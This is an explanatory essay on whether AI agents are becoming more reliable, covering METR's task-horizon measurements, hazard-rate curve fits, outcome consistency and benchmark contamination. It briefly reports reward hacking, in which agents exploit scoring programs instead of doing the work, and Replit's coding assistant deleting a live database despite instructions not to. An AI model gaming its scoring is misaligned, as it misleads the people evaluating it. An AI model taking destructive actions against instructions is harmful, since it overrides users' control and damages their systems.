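# Is AI becoming more reliable? What task horizons show, and how overlap with training data clouds the answer

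## What would it mean for AI to become more reliable, and why is it hard to tell?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, defines the reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the extent to which it functions as its developer or user intends. This definition covers failures as different as inventing a legal precedent and passing a private photograph to an outside program. Whether AI is becoming more reliable has become a practical question as people increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out whole jobs with little human oversight. Agents finish far longer tasks than they did a few years ago, and many people conclude that they must be making fewer mistakes. Critics reply that direct measurements of mistakes show much slower progress, and that the tests may overlap with the systems' training data. Judging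 between these views requires knowing how the systems learn and what a test score measures.

### How a language model learns, and what an agent does

An agent is built around a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and code, the pretraining corpus, usually drawn from web crawls, books and articles. At each point it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on labelled examples of how to follow instructions, which number from thousands to millions according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical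 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the training process rewards some and penalises others. The reward may come from a second model trained on human rankings of answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works.

A model trained in this way still only writes text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. The model reads the state of the task and chooses an action, the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Each turn of this loop is a step, such as opening a file or changing a line of code. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and one bad step may be enough to make it fail. The safety report gives the example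 of a pop-up advertisement on a website, which can derail an entire task.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, or items, with a rule for marking the results. The headline figure is usually the success rate, the share of attempts that end in a correct result. An agent that tries 200 tasks once each and gets 120 right has a success rate of 60%. This figure doesn't show how the other 80 attempts went wrong or whether the agent would fail the same 80 tasks if it tried again. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks also tend to be well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

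### Three things that "more reliable" can mean

Suppose a bookkeeper prepares monthly accounts for several shops. Each set of accounts takes twenty entries, and a single wrong entry spoils the set. If she gets 95% of entries right, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance of a set with no errors is 0.95^20, or about 36%. She then links the shops' tills to her software, which fills in half the entries without error. She now makes only ten entries per set, and the chance of a set with no errors rises to about 60%. The shopkeepers see a large improvement, even though her error rate on the entries she makes herself is still 5%.

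She could also have raised her chance of a clean set to about 60% by keeping all twenty entries and halving her error rate, from 5% to 2.5%. A shopkeeper who sees only the finished accounts cannot tell which change she made. Similarly, an agent's success rate on the same tasks can rise because it makes fewer errors at each step or because a better tool reduces the number of steps. A higher success rate therefore doesn't by itself show higher per-step reliability, which is the probability of carrying out one step without an error that ruins the result.

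Reliability also involves getting the same result every time. Suppose a bookkeeper serves ten shops and has a 60% success rate. Six shops might get clean accounts every month while four never do, in which case the four owners will find another bookkeeper and the six can stop checking. Or every shop might get clean accounts in six months out of ten, in no pattern, and then all ten owners must check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks in a Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They object that an average success rate does not show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random. This problem affects language models because their output involves chance, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs.

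Researchers call the missing quantity outcome consistency, meaning the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, whether in success or failure. It can fall even as the success rate rises. A bookkeeper who gets one shop's accounts wrong every month is perfectly consistent. If she improves until she gets them right half the time, her success rate has risen but her consistency has fallen to its minimum. Her consistency rises again only as she approaches getting them right every time. Two people can therefore measure the same agent's improvement correctly and report opposite trends in its "reliability" if they haven't agreed on what the word means.

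### Why a test must stay out of the training data

A benchmark score matters as a guide to how an agent will perform on tasks outside the benchmark. It is a useful guide only if the model has not seen the test items before. Items that developers keep out of the training data are called held-out items. Success on them is evidence of generalisation, the ability to solve problems that were not in the training data. Researchers call it contamination when test items or their equivalents get into the training data.

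Asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes, a model might produce the answer "11:15" in any of three ways. It may have memorised the question and answer from its training data. It may have seen hundreds of similar timetable questions and applied the familiar procedure to new numbers. Or it may have seen nothing similar and worked out a method from what it has learned about clocks and addition. All three earn the same mark, but they differ in how well they work on new questions. A model that memorised the answer fails as soon as the departure time changes. A model that relies on similarity to past questions can handle that change but may fail when the question takes an unfamiliar form. The safety report says that accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone inserts an irrelevant piece of information, which fits this reliance on similarity.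 Such distractions mislead people too, so the finding is suggestive at most.

An agent can legitimately solve a task by drawing on similar examples from its training. Much human expertise consists of having seen similar cases, and an agent that handles routine invoices because it has trained on thousands of them is doing what its owner wants. But if a benchmark's items are better represented in the training data than the tasks the benchmark is meant to stand for, the score overstates what the agent will do elsewhere. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a gain "shallow generalisation" when it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

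One usual way to keep test items out of training data is to keep them secret. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, left most of its software tasks unpublished for this reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes this with approval in *The latest AI scaling graph*, an otherwise critical essay. The other usual way is to search the training data for test items and delete them, which researchers call decontamination.

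Deleting test questions from training data is hard at the present scale. Training datasets have gone from billions to trillions of data points, growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the safety report. Reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person almost 23,000 years, so software has to do the checking, usually by looking for matching strings of words. But people discuss published test questions in forums, translate them, and post solutions. A filter that finds the original sentence will generally miss the same problem posed in other words, which Spiesberger and colleagues call a semantic duplicate.

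Developers also deliberately add training material that resembles the tests, for legitimate reasons. Any task that can be marked automatically can serve as a benchmark item or as an exercise in reinforcement learning. Several makers of coding models now insert a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-style work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that 500 billion tokens of this kind raised one model's scores on three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, by between 3.5 and 7 percentage points. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the gain reflects skill that would show on any codebase or greater familiarity with the kind of task SWE-bench contains. Outsiders can seldom check for overlap themselves, because most developers do not publish their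 training data and, according to the safety report, most do not track or disclose contamination either.

### The dispute

The case that AI is becoming more reliable starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

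The bookkeeper shows why this is a natural conclusion. At 95% accuracy per entry, she produces a clean set of twenty about a third of the time. With two hundred entries, she would produce a clean set less than once in 25,000 attempts. If she starts to do so half the time, it is hard to believe that her error rate hasn't fallen. And since most of METR's tasks were unpublished, the agents can hardly have memorised all the answers.

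Sceptics make two independent complaints. The first is that reliability lags behind capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in the success rate had come with only small gains in consistency and related qualities. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not address reliable performance at all. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that records of agents' work inside OpenAI and Google show the agents completing much shorter jobs than the benchmark trend implies.

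The other complaint is that scores could rise even if models got no better at new problems, because growing training corpora should include more test items and near-equivalents of them. Spiesberger and colleagues propose a milder hypothesis, that this overlap partly explains rising scores on reasoning benchmarks. Keeping test items secret only partly addresses the problem, since a developer who has never seen METR's tasks can still train on thousands of similar ones.

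The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. METR (2026) warned, in a note on the limits of its own measure, that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over tasks of that length. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". On the sceptical side, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, the essay that announced the Princeton study, that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow. A straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Much of the disagreement is about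 that expectation, a conjecture that their data do not test.

How people should use agents depends on who is right. A tool that is wrong one time in ten can be worth having if someone can review its output quickly, but without a reviewer it has to be more reliable. According to METR's note, some tasks where failures have serious consequences and errors are hard to spot need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues ask for 99.9% to 99.999% in high-stakes work without supervision. For an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day, 98% means twenty failures a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one about every hundred days. The kind of failure also matters. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

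Forecasts and investment depend on the same question. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve will keep rising, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR's note describes how sensitive forecasts are to the way the curve is extended. In one prominent model, changing a single assumption about how fast the growth of time horizons will accelerate moved the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. If the past rise came from fewer errors at each step, there is some reason to expect it to carry over to other kinds of work. If much of it came from overlap with training data, progress should be fastest where developers can easily create practice tasks, as they can in programming, and forecasts that extend the software trend to the rest of the economy will be too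 optimistic.

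## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured, and how fast is it growing?

To find an agent's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the first version of METR's original paper, describes the method. The horizon refers only to the time people take. According to METR, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

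### Timing people and running agents

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to around 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the model writes a script that converts data from one format to another. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

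A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

To time the tasks, METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average and gave them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each agent now attempts every task six separate times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the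 scoring program instead of doing the work.

### Fitting the curve

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each agent's results. It can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted success rate, h is the 50% horizon, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls with task length. When t equals h, p(t) is one half. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, are (h/t)^b, so the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. Going from ten minutes to twenty therefore divides the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

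Suppose an agent attempts twenty tasks of 15 minutes, twenty of one hour and twenty of four hours, and succeeds at 16, 10 and 4 of them. Its odds of success are 4, 1 and 1/4. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so b is 1. The agent succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results don't fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the values of h and b that best match the observed successes and failures.

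More generally, the horizon at a success rate q is h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b). If b stays the same from one generation of agents to the next, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all grow at the same pace. If b falls, the 80% and 99% horizons grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Clearly something other than length makes many of these tasks easy or hard for an agent, and the curve does not account for it.

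### The trend

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. Lee puts the later figures at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. Kwa and colleagues found a longer doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

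The first large revision of the estimates supported a speed-up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) on the new ones. Part of this change came from the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models hadn't changed. METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains. But the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, so the new tasks can't fully explain the speed-up.

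*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the revision confirmed horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added tasks far longer than those in the original suite. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This does not settle whether the predicted slowdown has begun, because growth can remain exponential with a longer doubling time.

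### Half the time, or four times in five

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons had grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons but were roughly five times shorter. The table below gives both for several models. The 50% figures for the first four models come from METR, with confidence intervals in brackets, and those for Opus 4.6 come from Lee. The 80% figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and from *tdko's Shortform*, where the LessWrong user tdo (2025) passed on METR's results for GPT-5 and its predecessors.

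| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 80% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 20 min | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
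| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 27 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | about 12 h (5 h to 66 h) |

The January figures in the last column predate a correction that METR made in March 2026 to an error in its fitting procedure.

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. In the formula, b fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Opus 4.5 could sometimes complete many more long tasks but was hardly more reliable on half-hour ones. The Decoder concluded that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks". This comparison covers only two models, one of which has a very wide interval, and the two horizons grew at similar rates over the longer period that Kwa and colleagues studied. Still, the comparison shows that the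 headline 50% horizon can double with almost no change in the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time.

### Why the estimates become noisy

METR can find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

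Suppose, for example, that a suite has only twenty one-hour tasks and twenty four-hour tasks, and an agent solves 19 of the first group and 16 of the second. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 14 hours, far beyond any task the agent attempted. One more success on the four-hour tasks would move the estimate to 29 hours, and one fewer would move it to nine. One more failure on the one-hour tasks would raise the estimate to 43 hours, even though the agent did worse, because the curve would be flatter and reach 50% at a longer task length. METR's suite covers many more lengths, so a single result matters much less there, but its estimates for the best models rest on the same kind of extrapolation.

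This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that when the result caused excitement, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Estimates can also vary with the software around the model. On identical tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one testing system and 164 minutes with another, though this difference is well within the margin of error.

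Errors in these measurements can also understate what agents can do. The METR employee's essay points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The agents did these jobs imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons suggested they would.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many uses of agents need success rates far above 80%, so a 99% horizon would be more informative about reliability. METR gives several reasons for not reporting one. It would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. Using GPT-5's values from the original tasks, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would also fail only about twice in one pass through 228 tasks, which is too few failures to fit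 a curve to. And if faulty scoring programs rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, no agent could reach 99% on the suite.

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. This is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that b will stay roughly constant and that the curve still describes agents well when failures are rare. METR cannot test the second assumption with its tasks.

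### Whose time, and what kind of task?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the human timings, arguing that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its staff's peers. The timings could be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts, and people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. Those who failed might well have needed longer, in which case the tasks are harder than their stated lengths suggest. The timings could also be too long, because the contractors started each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour horizon in contractors' time could thus be 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task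 as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

An error of the same proportion at every task length would not change the doubling time. If all horizons were ten times too long, the true curve would run 3.3 doublings behind the published one, which is about two years at the original pace and 14 months at the pace that Time Horizon 1.1 gives for models since 2023. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would make progress look faster or slower than it is. Witkin's objection is strong here because, in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. These long tasks decide the newest models' scores. The November update raised the ceiling, but its longest tasks also rely on estimated human times.

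Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of the evidence comes from METR's own list of caveats. The tasks must have results that a program can score. None involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters directly for reliability, because an agent that can try again after an error will score well even if it errs often.

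METR replies that realism affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check. However, Kwa and colleagues designed their tests of the trend to detect only large differences, and the results do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work of real software engineers.

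Progress may also be slower on other kinds of work, because METR's suite consists largely of automatically scored tasks, which are the easiest to train for with reinforcement learning. To address this, the November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

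## Does a longer task horizon mean fewer errors per step?

The bookkeeper's chance of a clean set of accounts was 0.95^20. In the same way, an agent that has to get all n steps of a task right, and that succeeds at each with probability p however the others went, completes the task with probability p^n. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

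n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its 50% length is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the agent must halve its error rate to double that length.

The simplest argument that longer horizons mean fewer errors per step is that errors compound over long tasks, and it is fairly strong. Improving per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on ten-step tasks only from 90% to 99%, but on 693-step tasks it raises the rate from less than 0.1% to 50%. However, the argument assumes that any error makes the task fail and that the number of steps is known, whereas METR measures tasks by how many minutes they take humans.

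### An agent's half-life

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, restated the argument in human time. His model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, is the same at every point. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the formula is the same:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

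Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and T50 is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. The model doesn't require equal steps. A 60-minute task carries the same risk however it is divided, for example into six 10-minute tasks in a row. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

In the model, T50 determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, the 90% horizon about 1/7, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Ord calculated that, at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

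Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant. He had not run a formal statistical comparison and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. It already looked different for humans, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

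The version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of Forethought, a research group, adds an argument meant to work for any shape of curve. If the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the whole curve stretches sideways, and Ord infers that the hazard rate must have fallen by that factor. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. On this reasoning, agents' risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human was halving about every seven months.

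### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

The shape parameter k sets how the hazard changes over the course of a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k at 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far.

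Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. k was not clearly related to a model's capability. Models improved almost entirely through the curve's other parameter, which sets its scale. Hamilton interpreted the low k values to mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get past the early part of a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people, perhaps because they correct their errors.

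The table gives the consequences for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 (Hamilton's figure for people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| 99% horizon | 52 s | 3 s | 0.04 s |
| Success rate on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The 99% row is a reason to be wary of using these curves far from the middle, since it includes a horizon of 0.04 seconds, which is too short for a person to read a task. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. Yet Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the Weibull's 99% horizons are about a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Hamilton estimated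 that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are very rare.

Ord changed his mind in that essay, published in February 2026, and concluded that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. The improved fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

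This concession also weakens his argument about the size of the improvement, though he does not say so. Multiplying the horizons by some factor requires dividing the hazard by the same factor only if the hazard is constant. With k at 0.6, doubling all the horizons takes a cut of only about a third in the hazard at every point. The 50% horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. With a constant hazard, that would require a 180-fold fall in the risk per human minute, but with k at 0.6, a 23-fold fall would be enough (180^0.6). That is still a large improvement, but the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the value of k, which the data barely constrain.

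### A record at 50% and none at 80%

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-hazard model worst. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. The Weibull curve passes through both points only if k is about 0.48. METR said the 50% figure was the highest horizon it had published to date, in a statement reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 80% figure was lower than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released the same month.

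METR's interval for the 50% horizon is too wide for this to be strong evidence. If the true value is at the bottom of that interval, just under two hours, a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, not far from the 27 that METR reported. If the 80% horizon is held at 27 minutes and only the 50% horizon varies within that interval, k ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8. Hamilton fitted k for Opus 4.5 directly and got about the same value as for other agents. Ord had expected a value closer to the human one and admitted being puzzled.

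Part of the answer may be that METR reads the 80% figure off the fitted logistic curve. A few failures on short tasks flatten that curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tested how much this matters by changing the results of the later model Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

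Errors in the human timings also flatten the curve. METR estimates that four in five of its expert guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value, so a two-hour task could easily be recorded as an eight-hour one. A rough correction for this noise cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The k implied by these two horizons rises from about 0.49 to 0.63, so some of the apparent decline in hazard is probably measurement error.

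The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), a personal project, refitted METR's data without assuming a logistic shape and got horizons for Opus 4.5 of about 3.7 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. That 80% horizon is longer than a constant hazard would predict. It would be rash to prefer one hobbyist's fit to METR's, but METR's 27-minute figure clearly depends on more than how Opus 4.5 did on half-hour tasks.

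A commenter in the LessWrong thread noticed that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, and on about half of those between four and sixteen hours. Many of the two-to-four-hour tasks were in cybersecurity. If Opus 4.5's failures came only from a constant risk of failure per minute, it would not have done better on the longer tasks, so the kind of task must have mattered as well as its length.

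### Other ways to lengthen a horizon

Even if the hazard were constant and METR had measured it perfectly, we could not tell from it how often agents make mistakes, because an agent that notices an error can often undo it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and catches none of these errors. Its 50% length is 69 steps. If it learns to catch and repair half of its errors, only 0.5% of its steps ruin the task, and its 50% length doubles to 138 steps, even though it makes errors as often as before. Its per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.5% because that measure counts only the errors that ruin the result.

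Better recovery from mistakes is a real gain in reliability for many purposes, and someone who sees only the finished work has no reason to care how it came about. But the difference between avoiding mistakes and recovering from them matters when mistakes can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo emailing the file to the wrong person. METR's tasks rarely penalise mistakes, so agents get nearly full credit for recovering, including in some cases where the recovery would come too late in real work.

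An agent's horizon can also grow because it takes fewer steps. METR says agents take fewer actions than people do on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise it. Suppose an agent with a per-step reliability of 99% needs 69 steps for a task that takes a person an hour. Its 50% horizon is one hour. If its successor needs half as many steps for the same work, the horizon becomes two hours with no change in per-step reliability. Better tools can have this effect, as the till software did for the bookkeeper. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from such tools, including code interpreters and programs that check the model's work, and not from larger models. Conversely, if newer agents take more steps than older ones for the same work, for instance because they test it more often, their per-step reliability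 must have improved by more than their horizons did.

These possibilities fit into one formula. Let e be the share of steps on which the agent makes an error, r the share of those errors that it repairs, and m the number of human minutes' worth of work that it gets through in one step. If errors are rare and independent, then

T50 ≈ 0.69 × m / (e × (1 − r))

T50 doubles if e halves, if r rises from zero to a half, or if m doubles. A horizon is a single number, so it can't determine all three. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown together, but that doesn't show which of the three changed, because each change stretches the whole curve by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to several causes, including greater reliability.

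An agent's horizon may also grow because it has learned something new, which changes the curve differently. Imagine an agent with a per-step reliability of 99.9% on the kinds of task it understands, which make up 60% of a test at every length. It always fails the other 40%, perhaps because they require cryptography that it never learned. Its overall success rate on tasks of n steps is 0.6 × 0.999^n, which reaches 50% at 182 steps. If it then learns cryptography and becomes equally reliable on those tasks, its 50% horizon grows almost fourfold, to 693 steps, even though it is no more reliable on the tasks it could already do. Before it learned cryptography, it had no 80% horizon, since its success rate never rose above 60%. Learning new kinds of task can therefore move the two horizons by very different amounts, which may be part of what happened with Opus 4.5.

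### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the shape of the curve

METR's curve would show the same point for any two agents that each succeed on 50% of attempts at 100-step tasks, even if they fail in different ways. One agent might have a 50% chance of solving any given task, which works out at a per-step reliability of 99.3%. The other might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, so it makes no fatal errors on the tasks it can solve. On a task picked at random, the first agent would succeed five times in a row 3% of the time (0.5^5), and the second would do so 50% of the time.

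Real agents fall between these extremes, as GPT-5 did on tasks near its horizon, but lean towards the second. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length affected the outcome. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as an average task 4.7 times as long.

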